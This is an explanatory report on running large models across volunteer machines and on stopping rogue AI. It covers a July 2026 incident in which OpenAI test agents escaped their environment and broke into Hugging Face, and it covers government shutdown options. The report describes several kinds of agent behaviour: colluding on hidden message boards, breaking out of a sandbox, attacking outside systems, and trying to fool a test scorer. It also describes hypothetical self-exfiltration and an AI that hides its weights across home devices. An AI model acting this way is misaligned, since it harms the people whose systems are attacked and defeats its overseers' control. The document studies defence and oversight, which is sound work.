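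The user's computer keeps a copy of everything it sent to each server, so if one disappears, a replacement can rebuild the lost intermediate results and carry on. Borzunov and colleagues tested this method, called Petals, on a small version of BLOOM split over four graphics cards, and made 1% of transfers fail. For 128 tokens, Petals ran at 3.38 tokens per second, while a system that restarted the reply after each failure managed 0.18. The restarting system was so slow because a reply of that length takes 128 × 4 = 512 transfers, and only about one attempt in 170 would finish without a failure. For 1,024 tokens, Petals ran at 2.17 tokens per second, while the restarting system did not finish within an hour. Without failures, Petals was slower than the restarting system, at 11.4 tokens per second against 17.1 for the 128-token text.

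Recovery would matter even more with 21 machines. A 500-token reply would need 10,500 transfers, so if one in 10,000 failed, about two in three replies would have at least one failed transfer.

When a server leaves, there must also be another that can run its layers. Petals servers regularly check which layers are short of capacity and switch to those if the whole network would gain enough. Borzunov and colleagues simulated 206 participants who came and went, with about 100 to 110 online at the busiest times and 15 to 25 at the quietest. The model stayed available throughout, but it was unavailable most of the time when servers picked their layers at random and never switched.

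### Systems of 2025 and 2026

Gradient, a company that builds software for decentralised AI, released a successor called Parallax in October 2025. It plans in two stages (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025, *Parallax*). It first assigns layers to machines, keeping each copy of the model within one region and on as few machines as possible, because an extra hop adds more time than an extra machine saves. Then it picks the fastest chain of machines for each request and can combine pieces from different copies. Machines publish new measurements of their speed every second or two.

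When a machine leaves, its measurements expire and Parallax sends new requests elsewhere. If no remaining machine holds a particular layer, Parallax reassigns the layers. Calculating a new plan for 256 cards took less than 10 ms, but the affected machines then have to load their new weights, which takes much longer.

Tong and colleagues tested Parallax with Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on seven machines with gaming graphics cards. The machines were in separate data centres with about 10 ms of network delay between them, a much easier setting than volunteers' homes. In one test Parallax completed 0.40 requests per second, compared with 0.11 for an earlier system called HexGen.

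In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured where the time went when they ran a 30-billion-parameter model on three machines with Petals. Communication took 18% of the time when the machines were in one data centre and 57% when they were in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Their own system, BloomBee, compresses the messages and divides the work into smaller batches, so that a machine can compute one batch while another is in transit. With connections slowed to 20 Mbit/s, BloomBee produced 67 tokens per second, 1.76 times as many as Petals. It was generating 32 replies at once, so each reply grew by about two tokens per second.

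BloomBee can also reduce the number of trips. A small model on the user's computer predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model accepted three tokens per pass, the transit time in the trillion-parameter example would fall from about 1 second per token to 0.35. But the predictions make every message bigger, and on slow connections sending the extra data takes more time than the technique saves. BloomBee switched it off in every network except the fast data-centre one.

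The closest real system to the example is *Cascadia* (2026), which ran a model called Inkling on eleven PCs with 64 GB of memory each. Inkling is a mixture-of-experts model, with many sections called experts, only a few of which are used for each token. It has 975 billion parameters in total, but each token needs only 41 billion. The PCs produced 60 tokens per second across 88 conversations, or about 0.7 per conversation. That is close to the speed of BLOOM on Petals in 2022, although Inkling is more than five times as large as BLOOM and the hardware was different.

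Members of the public can join such a network too. SwarmLLM, an early-stage program, automatically connects each new installation to a public network, according to details its developers published in September 2026. They report running a 14-billion-parameter model across three machines on two continents. A new installation normally finds the network through a built-in address, but it can also join with an invite code or find other members on the same local network. Each existing member keeps a record of up to 200 others, so it could reconnect without the built-in address.

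### Breaking the chain

A defender can stop the trillion-parameter model, which runs on 63 machines with three holding each piece, by removing all three holders of any one piece. Participants have to announce which layers they hold, so the defender can find these machines the same way users do. Kalavai's *Public Petals Swarm*, a guide to joining such a network, says a model is ready once every piece has at least one holder.

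Complete copies are much harder to stop. The table gives the chance of halting the model when the defender tries to stop every machine and each attempt succeeds or fails independently.

| Chance of stopping any given machine | 21 machines, one per piece | 63 machines, three per piece | 63 complete copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | practically 1 | practically 1 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | practically 1 | 0.94 | practically 0 |
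| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.16 | practically 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.003 | practically 0 |

The spare copies protect the model against accidents and weak defenders, but not against a defender who can stop half the machines. The 63 complete copies would need far more hardware. Each would need 500 GB of storage and enough memory to run at a useful speed.

A sharded model that has been halted may start running again. In Petals and Parallax, the remaining machines can load the missing piece if they can still get the weights. One piece of the example model is about 24 GB and would take 32 minutes to download at 100 Mbit/s, the minimum speed that Petals asked of its servers. A machine that had already stored the piece would need less time. SwarmLLM looks for missing pieces both on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and on other members' machines, so a defender would have to block both sources.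 If a model's weights are public, someone will almost certainly still have a copy.

A defender who can't cut off the weights has to remove enough machines that the rest can't hold the model. With 63 machines, that means removing at least 43, leaving no more than 20. The defender also has to keep new volunteers from joining.

### Machines that read the user's text

Sending a request through strangers' computers gives those strangers a chance to read it. Borzunov and colleagues warned in 2022 that the servers running a model's first layers could recover the user's words. These servers receive a vector for each token, and anyone with the published model has the table that matches tokens to vectors. SwarmLLM's developers list converting tokens into vectors on the user's own machine as a privacy feature, but Petals, the system the 2022 warning was about, did the same.

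Machines further along the chain receive values that several layers have already transformed, which makes the text harder to recover but not safe. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attack in which a participant reconstructs the prompt from the values it receives. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) gives an example in which the reconstruction of a paragraph about the filming of a music video contains most of the original words, with small mistakes such as "directs" for "directed". One example doesn't establish how often the attack works.

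A longer chain of machines is more likely to include a snooper. If one machine in 20 belongs to a snooper, a randomly chosen chain of 21 machines includes at least one of them 66% of the time. Encrypting the connections, as SwarmLLM does, prevents anyone who only relays the messages from reading them. But a machine that runs part of the model has to decrypt the values to compute with them, so its owner can still read them.

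SwarmLLM offers a stronger option, in which the user's machine runs both the first and last layers. This adds about one round trip per token, or 10% to the transit time in the example. Strangers then never handle the text or the vectors that directly represent it, but they still handle the kind of intermediate values that the two attacks use. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much those values can reveal about the prompt. A defence could lower that limit by removing information from the values, but the later layers need much of the same information to produce the reply. Borzunov and colleagues advise people with sensitive data to use only servers they trust, which avoids the problem but leaves fewer machines to choose from.

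### Machines that return false results

A participant may return wrong values to influence someone's answer, or to collect a reward without doing the work. A false result affects only the replies that pass through that machine, because it does not change the model as a poisoned training update would. *NanoZK* (2026) says a dishonest provider of a whole model might run a cheaper model, lower the numerical precision or send a stock reply. *TOPLOC* (2025) adds that a provider could secretly retrain the model to be biased or insert hidden instructions before the user's prompt.

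Users can send the same request through two separate chains and compare the answers, but this doubles the work. Borzunov and colleagues also suggested validators that send test requests and ban servers that answer wrongly. A validator would need about 300 tests to have a 95% chance of catching a server that cheats on 1% of its requests. It would probably miss a server that cheats only on a particular topic.

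Their 2022 paper also proposed a financial penalty. Servers would deposit a pledge and publish a hash, a short fingerprint, of their inputs and outputs. Anyone who had the inputs could repeat the calculation and claim the pledge if a trusted third party confirmed a mismatch. However, different chips can round the same calculation slightly differently, so honest machines could produce different hashes.

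TOPLOC, the method that Prime Intellect used to check INTELLECT-2's contributors, uses a fingerprint that tolerates small differences. According to *VeriLLM* (2025), the fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so a 500-token reply needs only about 4 KB. But the checker needs the weights and a lot of GPU memory to repeat the calculation, according to *TensorCommitments* (2026). For the trillion-parameter model, this means another 21 cards, although the checker can process a finished reply in parallel instead of token by token. *VeriLLM* argues that the user also has to trust the checker. The fingerprint covers only the last layer's values, so it can show that a reply is wrong but not which of the 21 machines caused the error.

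*DiFR* (2025) proposes checking only a random sample of replies against a trusted copy of the model. This requires nothing extra from the provider, and in a small study it worked on ordinary commercial services that offer Llama 3.1 8B. It is much better suited to catching recurring faults, such as reduced precision, than a single deliberately altered reply.

Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to repeat the calculation or trust a checker, but *TensorCommitments* reports that these proofs take minutes per query for large language models. *NanoZK* tries to make them practical by proving each layer separately. If a provider proves only some layers to save time and knows in advance which ones, it can cheat on the others.

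### Models that run on one computer

A model that runs on its owner's computer avoids these problems because no stranger handles the text or the results, though the owner still has to trust the downloaded file.

At four bits per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB and fits on one 24 GB graphics card. QwQ-32B, the starting point for INTELLECT-2, is this size, but compressing it to four bits might lower its AIME score of 76.6. Borzunov and colleagues found that eight-bit compression barely changed BLOOM's results, but they did not publish the same comparison for four bits.

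Much smaller models run faster than most people read. *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026) measured 127 tokens per second for a one-billion-parameter Llama model on an Apple M2 computer, and 33 on a Jetson, a small circuit board with 8 GB of memory. SwarmLLM's developers measured 30 tokens per second for a three-billion-parameter model on a gaming laptop. They warn that small models use software tools unreliably and ramble when the prompt is long, which makes them poorly suited to work as agents.

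Since early 2026, hobbyists have also run some of the largest open models on single computers. With a mixture-of-experts model, the computer can keep in memory the parts that every token needs and read the experts chosen for each token from disk. Willison (2026) relays a report that someone ran the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 on a MacBook with 96 GB of memory. The model uses 32 billion parameters per token, or 16 GB at four bits, instead of the full 500 GB. BLOOM needs all its parameters for every token, so the same method took at least 5.5 seconds per token in Borzunov and colleagues' best case, even with the weights in fast memory.

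WASTE, a program that does this for the newer Kimi K3, generates 0.32 to 0.34 tokens per second on a MacBook with 64 GB of memory, according to its developers. The model's file is 982 GiB, about twice the size of the one in the example. At about three seconds per token, the laptop is only about three times slower than the chain of 21 gaming cards.

This weakens the advantage that sharding gives a defender. Removing every holder of one piece does not stop a laptop that has the whole model on its disk, and the laptop can keep running without an internet connection. For now its speed limits what it can do, since at a third of a token per second it would produce fewer than 30,000 tokens a day.

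## Many agents, one operator: the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

About 700 AI agents took part in the attack that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, sharing discoveries and dividing up the work. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. Every account published so far places the models behind these agents on the computers of one company, OpenAI. The agents therefore depended on OpenAI to keep running, unlike a model that someone runs entirely on their own laptop. OpenAI was able to stop them, but it didn't realise it needed to for more than a week.

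### A test that turned into an attack

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could break into computer systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company also sells to customers, and the other was an experimental model that only a few of its staff used. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known weakness and has to exploit it. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible.

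On 8 July OpenAI started runs with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some found they could leave messages for one another on an internal service they all shared, and some then left their test environment and reached the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the next few days from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt did the investigation for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

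They found that by the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, including over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began.

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents could already produce the required answers by a shortcut, but they thought the scorer might reject answers obtained that way.

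The attack on Hugging Face's internal systems ran from 11 to 13 July. Agents ran their own commands on 41 of the workers (separate units) that process datasets for the site. They also gained administrator rights over some of its clusters and downloaded four private collections of source code. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to concern ExploitGym and a similar test. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July.

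### Where the models ran

OpenAI ran the test on its own infrastructure, according to the Hugging Face reconstruction. The agents used outside machines only to relay traffic, store files and run commands. Their main base outside OpenAI was an environment rented by a customer of Modal, a cloud provider. OpenAI (2026) also counted four accounts on four outside services that agents had entered with passwords or keys already exposed on the internet. They used one as a relay and another for storage, and only read data from the other two.

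At Hugging Face, agents installed a small program that fetched new commands every five seconds and sent back the results. Like a bot, the program depended on outside commands, so stopping the models at OpenAI would leave it with no new ones to run.

OpenAI has not published how many copies of each model the agents ran on. One copy can work on many conversations at once, so the 1,200 agents may have needed far fewer than 1,200 copies.

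The agents had no single leader whose loss would have stopped the rest. One of them, which called itself PHASEONE[big], gave out about 20% of the assignments on the message board on 9 July, but only about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. Around the start of 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment. All the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified were gone by that morning.

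Wijk and colleagues do not know why this happened. The agents that stopped came from two batches with different starting times, so a common cause inside OpenAI's systems seems likely. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, partly because the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer. But the agents that were still running took the four collections of source code early on 13 July.

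Nobody has reported that model weights left OpenAI, but the company does not directly address the question in its report. On 19 July, agents gained administrator rights over a cluster in OpenAI's research environment and read 956 stored passwords, keys and similar secrets. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data, but does not say whether the agents could have reached the weights from that cluster.

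Wijk and colleagues could not settle this either, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security breach and everything after 13 July. The file sizes are somewhat reassuring. One of the larger files that agents moved was 731 MB, while a compressed trillion-parameter model takes up about 500 GB, nearly 700 times as much. A transfer that large should be easier to spot, but OpenAI's monitoring had already missed a great deal.

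### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI's report and Hugging Face's disclosures give the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no action to stop it |
| 27 June | An alert led OpenAI staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board | Let the run continue |
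| 5 July | OpenAI staff found that agents had taken over the shared service, which had failed under the load | Took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face was dealing with an intruder in its systems | Cut off the intruder's access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose model was behind it | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
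| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI pointed to unusual activity in the shared service | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |

OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July, and both detailed reports came out on 26 August.

The agents first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 4:38 am UTC on 11 July. OpenAI began stopping the test runs at 5:37 pm on 19 July, eight days and 13 hours later. The alert that prompted this came at 12:03 pm that day, so OpenAI took about five and a half hours to respond, less than 3% of the total delay. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) attributes the delay to inadequate monitoring.

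Better alarms would have solved only part of the problem. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders knew which test the suspicious activity came from and that its agents were using a message board, but the staff on call advised that they did not need to stop the activity. Another 22 days passed before OpenAI began stopping the runs that followed the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some could have led to an earlier response.

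OpenAI responded more strongly on 5 July, removing the agents' access to the shared service and rebuilding it, but it left the models in use. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI also deleted the old messages. By 8 July agents had found another way to leave messages. OpenAI had trained the experimental model while agents could use the earlier boards, and it believes this training had reinforced the habit of looking for such channels, which deleting the messages could not undo.

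Hugging Face noticed the attack without help from OpenAI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to its security software, which uses a language model to separate serious signals from routine ones. The last agent action in Hugging Face's reconstruction was at 2:14 pm UTC on 13 July, almost 58 hours after the first leak, and most of that time fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

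Hugging Face protected itself by closing the route in, but it could not switch off the agents and did not know who could. In its announcement, it considered that the agents might be running on either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open model with no restrictions. These call for very different responses, because only a commercial model has a company that can cut off access. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the attacker only as an AI agent framework.

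The two companies connected OpenAI's agents to the attack almost by accident. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because the attacker had taken them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. Neither company has said when Hugging Face first saw that name, or whether it could have led the companies to talk sooner.

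Dependence on outside AI services also hampered the investigation. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the material contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own hardware, and says the analysis took hours when it would normally take days. It now advises other organisations to have such a model ready before they need one.

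Schneier, a security expert, thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. For a week, nobody outside OpenAI could rule out that it had. He also asks why the US government has not charged OpenAI under its computer crime law. One of his readers replied that prosecutors would struggle to prove intent. Having one operator at least gives the authorities a company to investigate.

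### What OpenAI switched off

OpenAI first blocked the test runs and then the whole test. Early on 20 July it also closed 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that they had created. It cut the research environment's outside connections and started to rebuild the damaged cluster. OpenAI describes no activity by these agents after that. It is plausible that there was none, because the machines and accounts belonged to OpenAI, but no outside investigator has published a check of this period.

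For GPT-5.6 Sol, stopping the activity meant ending certain runs. The model stayed available to customers, and Wijk and colleagues used it to analyse the transcripts in August.

The experimental model came much closer to a full shutdown. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything using its family of models was shut down, and OpenAI had locked the weights. On 25 July, the company stopped all remaining training and use of the model and its derivatives. It moved the stored copies to restricted storage and began to encrypt them with new keys. The weights still exist, so how well the shutdown holds depends largely on whether OpenAI has found every copy.

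On 29 July, six days after staff reported the family shut down, OpenAI found and shut down another version from the same family. It had received little traffic. Although OpenAI owned all the machines, its list of what was running on them was incomplete.

OpenAI is now building tools that can stop every run of a given test or type of agent at once. It also now expects responders to pause the activity behind a serious alert if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June more directly than better detection would, because it makes stopping the default when people are unsure. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it made that estimate after it knew what to look for.

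### What stays behind when a model stops

Stopping an agent does not remove the files it has written. On 19 July, agents running a different experimental OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to regain administrator access to the shared service. Shutting down the first model alone would not have prevented this, because the later agents did not need the earlier ones to be running.

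OpenAI could clean up most of these files because they were on its own systems. Anthropic had a harder problem in an incident it disclosed on 30 July 2026. During a security test, its model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers download code from. The package ran on 15 outside systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

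A package is an ordinary program that can run on a machine that has no contact with the model that wrote it, so stopping the model does not remove the package. Someone has to take it out of the public library and then, as after a botnet takedown, get the owners of the affected machines to clean them.

### Whether such models could run elsewhere

OpenAI's control over its agents depended on the models staying on its machines. A model that copied itself to other hardware would escape that control, but it would need to obtain its own weights, get access to suitable accelerators, install itself there and avoid discovery long enough to be useful.

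The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has measured parts of this process in simplified settings. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that success rates on some of the component tasks had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years, but judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. That judgement predates both models in the July attack, so it is a poor guide to what they could do.

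The attack provides more recent evidence about some of the skills that would help a model find somewhere to run. The agents broke into real systems that staff were defending, used other people's machines and accounts for days, and collected keys to Hugging Face's cloud services. But the published accounts describe no attempt to copy a model's weights or start a copy elsewhere. The agents were trying to pass a test, and Wijk and colleagues did not examine what they might have done with a different aim.

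Suitable hardware would have been another obstacle to running a copy of the model. The agents' outside bases only ran small programs and stored files. OpenAI describes its experimental model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a copy would probably have needed a group of data-centre accelerators.

Sending the weights would take much less time than OpenAI took to notice the attack. At 1 Gbit/s, a 500 GB file takes about 67 minutes to transfer, and the agents were active for more than eight days between the first leak at Hugging Face and OpenAI's order to stop. In July, that delay gave the agents more time to do damage, but OpenAI could still shut them down. If a model had used that time to start a copy on someone else's accelerators, the copy would have kept running even after OpenAI stopped every run on its own machines.

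## Stopping an AI that has already spread worldwide

If an AI copied itself onto computers in many countries, no single company could stop it the way OpenAI stopped its agents in July 2026. No government has faced such a case, so plans for it are based on reasoning and tabletop exercises.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper by Vermeer (2025), examines three drastic options: nuclear explosions in space, a worldwide internet shutdown, and AI tools that attack the rogue AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a broader plan that starts with much milder measures. Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, so where the two agree, their opinions are not fully independent.

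Vermeer assumes that the AI has spread worldwide or soon will, and that it is already known to pose an imminent, catastrophic danger to people and to the US government. He also assumes that the United States must act alone and at short notice. These conditions rule out most gentler measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, closing off parts of a network or bargaining with the AI. He leaves out missile strikes on power and computing sites too, because he doubts anyone could carry them out on a global scale.

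### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, a sudden electric field that creates voltages in wires. Vermeer concentrates on the first, very fast part of the pulse, which can damage electronics. The field peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, and above a certain size a bigger warhead hardly raises the peak. In a short piece of wire, the voltage is roughly the field multiplied by the length. For an antenna one centimetre long, that gives

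50,000 V/m × 0.01 m = 500 V,

which could destroy the small components connected to it. Longer cables pick up more.

Buildings weaken the pulse. A metal-clad building without windows cuts the field to a tenth, so the same antenna inside it would pick up about 50 volts. Masonry and concrete weaken the field less, but still significantly. Many devices also have built-in protection against static electricity. Vermeer suspects that large computing sites, the most likely targets, may be among the better-shielded buildings. He sees no way to measure the damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

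A single burst affects more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area gets less than half the peak field. Only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland, get more than three-quarters of it. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 bursts. To cover a tenth of the world's land, the number is

(0.1 × 150 million km²) ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 bursts.

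By the same calculation, covering all the world's land would take 1,500 bursts. They could not all happen at once, because each burst disturbs the atmosphere, and the next has to wait an unknown length of time for it to recover.

Other nuclear powers would see the United States launching warheads that would cripple their infrastructure. Vermeer warns that this would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war and could bring a nuclear response, unless the United States had explained its plan first and the other powers believed it. The wait between bursts would increase that risk, since those governments would have to decide how to respond while more explosions were to come.

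A pulse over a wide area is most useful when nobody knows where the AI is running, but that is also when the bursts must cover the most ground. If the authorities know the locations, they can cut the power there and do far less harm.

Even a successful nuclear pulse attack might hurt people more than the AI. Power lines are long and exposed, so a slower part of the pulse can wreck the grid even where electronics inside buildings survive. Data centres have their own generators, and *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) reports two recent events in which backup power kept them running after they lost their grid connection. Homes and water pumps often have no backup. Vermeer concludes that a nuclear pulse may not be a viable option.

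### Shutting down the internet

A worldwide internet shutdown would be meant to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and coordinating its existing copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do this, and all three need cooperation from organisations the US government does not control.

| What would stop | Who would have to act | What might still work |
|---|---|---|
| Routing, which directs traffic between networks | Nearly all the largest backbone companies, at about the same time | Routes through smaller and private networks |
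| The root name servers, at the top of the internet's address directory | The 12 organisations that run the 13 servers | Stored records, and connections that use numerical addresses |
| The physical links | Operators of over 1,000 exchange points and over 600 undersea cables, some of them still planned | Private links, connections within countries, satellites |

The routing option is hard to organise because nobody publishes a list of the backbone companies, and Vermeer thinks most of them are probably outside the United States. If only the American ones complied, they might isolate the United States while the AI kept running elsewhere. Other networks' monitoring systems could also treat the shutdown as a fault and automatically undo it.

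The United States could reach the name servers more easily. Nine of the 12 operators are based there, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But the 13 servers exist as nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and many other machines store records of their own. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail only after about a day. The AWS outage of October 2025 showed that losing the directory badly disrupts ordinary services. An AI that had saved the numerical addresses of its other copies would not need the directory, though.

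Vermeer considers a complete physical disconnection impossible in any useful time, because it would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites. A partial disconnection is more realistic because traffic is highly concentrated. By one 2016 estimate, 50% to 70% of all internet traffic passed through data centres in a single county in Virginia. Vermeer believes that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. Some fast routes would remain, because large content companies have private connections that bypass the public exchange points.

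Each of these measures would at best contain the AI. Complete copies would keep running on their own machines and could reconnect once the network came back. People would have to find and remove the copies before then, and organise this without the internet.

### Programs that would hunt the AI or crowd it out

The remaining option in Vermeer's paper is to use other AI programs against the rogue one. His RAND colleague Edward Geist came up with "digital vermin", which would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up processing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown, but he calls them highly speculative.

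Both kinds of program would have to break into computers, including some that the rogue AI had taken over and perhaps secured. Vermeer expects that their makers could do this, because by then somebody would have built an AI with the necessary skill. It is less certain that digital vermin could change fast enough to survive the rogue AI's countermeasures. An off switch would let people remove them afterwards, but the rogue AI might find and use it. Vermeer is willing to do without one if the danger is great enough, which would leave people trying to recover with a second self-copying program on their computers.

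To beat an adaptable rogue AI, a hunter/killer AI may need as much independence as its opponent, and Vermeer doubts that people could give it that much and still control it. It would have one important advantage: its operators could openly run it on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. It would lose that advantage if the authorities had switched off the data centres to stop the rogue AI.

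Vermeer would use these tools first, then restrict the internet, and keep the nuclear pulse as a last resort. He doubts that even this combination would be enough. He argues that if governments planned together before a crisis, they could use quick local and national measures instead of relying on one country to act on the whole world.

### Matching the response to the incident

Gruetzemacher's plan has more room for such local measures because it does not start from a single worst case. He adopts the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. Response plans can help only if control can be regained, so he wants governments to act beforehand to prevent cases where it can't.

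His response starts from what an AI needs to survive, in five categories:

- data centres
- networks
- autonomous robots
- factories and other production
- power generation and distribution

These five are roughly in order of how much harm shutting them down would do, with power causing the most. Gruetzemacher argues that an advanced AI needs all five to operate worldwide, although some of them might be enough for it to survive in one region. This describes a future AI better than a present one. The agents in the Hugging Face attack did not need robots, and the list leaves out human maintenance staff, on whom every AI system still depends.

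The right way to cut off these supports depends on whether the AI is working against people. In an accident, such as many AI agents reacting to one another too fast for anyone to follow, breaking the links between the agents ends the problem. Gruetzemacher recommends doing this with circuit breakers, which are automatic stops that people prepare in advance and can quickly reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors have emergency shutdown systems. A circuit breaker should be designed so that the systems end up disconnected if it fails.

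An adversarial AI would adapt to a stop of this kind and wait for the reset. Gruetzemacher proposes that people respond to such an AI with deliberately chosen steps of increasing severity. Each step needs approval from a higher authority and stays in force until someone has verified that the danger is over. He divides both kinds of response into three classes.

| Class | Scale | Against an accident | Against an adversary |
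|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most about one data centre | Automatic off switches, isolated test environments, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, AI countermeasures |
| 1 | Significant limits on infrastructure | Emergency orders to shut down AI systems, dividing national networks | Network shutdowns, denying access to computing, international action |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns in several countries at once, separating infrastructure across borders | Shutting down power and production |

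Even class 0 can require more than ending a program. According to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August 2026 that emergency controls may also need to cut an agent's network access and its links to the machines running its model.

Gruetzemacher's table lists automatic measures for class 2, but he says elsewhere that they generally don't suit it, because a false alarm could shut down a country's power. His plan also depends on telling accidents from attacks, but he doesn't explain how. Officials who mistake an adversary for an accident will reset the circuit breaker and let the adversary continue, while the opposite mistake may keep essential services off for much longer than necessary. The July 2026 attack would have been hard to classify, because nobody had intended the agents to work together, yet they found ways around the controls on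 them.

Vermeer doubts that people could disconnect enough of the internet to stop a capable AI. Gruetzemacher replies that even partial disruption can be useful, though he accepts that the AI would probably still spread.

Suppose a partial shutdown cuts an AI's connection from 1 Gbit/s to 10 Mbit/s. Copying a 500 GB set of weights would then take 4.6 days instead of 67 minutes, but sending a 10-kilobyte message, enough for a few pages of instructions, would still take less than a hundredth of a second. The shutdown could therefore slow an AI that still has to move its weights to new machines. It would do little to stop established copies from coordinating, and it would not affect weights already in place. Gruetzemacher's view fits the first days of an incident, while Vermeer assumes that the AI has already spread.

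### Before the AI has spread

Gruetzemacher sorts adversarial AIs by how capable they are and how deeply they have established themselves.

| | Few footholds | Many footholds |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable | A nuisance: it resists shutdown but is fairly easy to contain | A swarm of simple agents that copy themselves across clouds and home devices |
| Highly capable | An AI that has just escaped and still depends on machines people can identify | An entrenched AI that prepares for countermeasures and may control money or property |

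He calls the period just after a capable AI escapes the "self-exfiltration window". The AI is already dangerous, but it has no spare copies or backup machines, so stopping a small number of identifiable computers may be enough. Colgan and colleagues think cutting electricity would be most useful in a similar case, where a moderately dangerous AI is running on hardware that the authorities can identify. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could legally cut the power quickly.

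There could be little time to stop an AI that is copying itself. If each copy started one more copy every day, a single escaped copy would become 128 after a week and more than 16,000 after two. A shortage of suitable chips would probably slow this growth a great deal, but the example shows why a delay of days matters much more than in an ordinary security incident. After OpenAI's agents first extracted data from Hugging Face, OpenAI took more than eight days to begin stopping them.

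This is awkward for Gruetzemacher's framework, because he calls for a slower, deliberate response to adversaries, and an escaping AI is an adversary that people need to stop at once. He does allow automatic triggers against adversaries in extreme cases where people can no longer respond properly, but by then it may be too late to stop the AI.

A better solution is his proposal that AI companies set up their own internal circuit breakers, since they are probably the only ones who can stop an adversarial AI while the incident is still in class 0. A company could, for example, automatically stop all runs of a model if a large part of its weights began to leave the building. A false alarm would interrupt one company's service, which is tolerable compared with an unnecessary national blackout.

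### Removing every copy before restoring service

Once the authorities have contained an AI, they have to remove the threat before turning everything back on. Otherwise, Gruetzemacher warns, the crisis returns to where it was before the shutdown. A machine that was running the AI when the power went off may load it again when the power comes back.

An AI could also prepare for this. In Gruetzemacher's example, it splits its weights among many home devices and leaves behind a small program that watches the news for signs that restrictions are ending, then puts the AI back together. A copy sharded this way needs every piece, but storage is cheap, so the AI could keep many spares of each.

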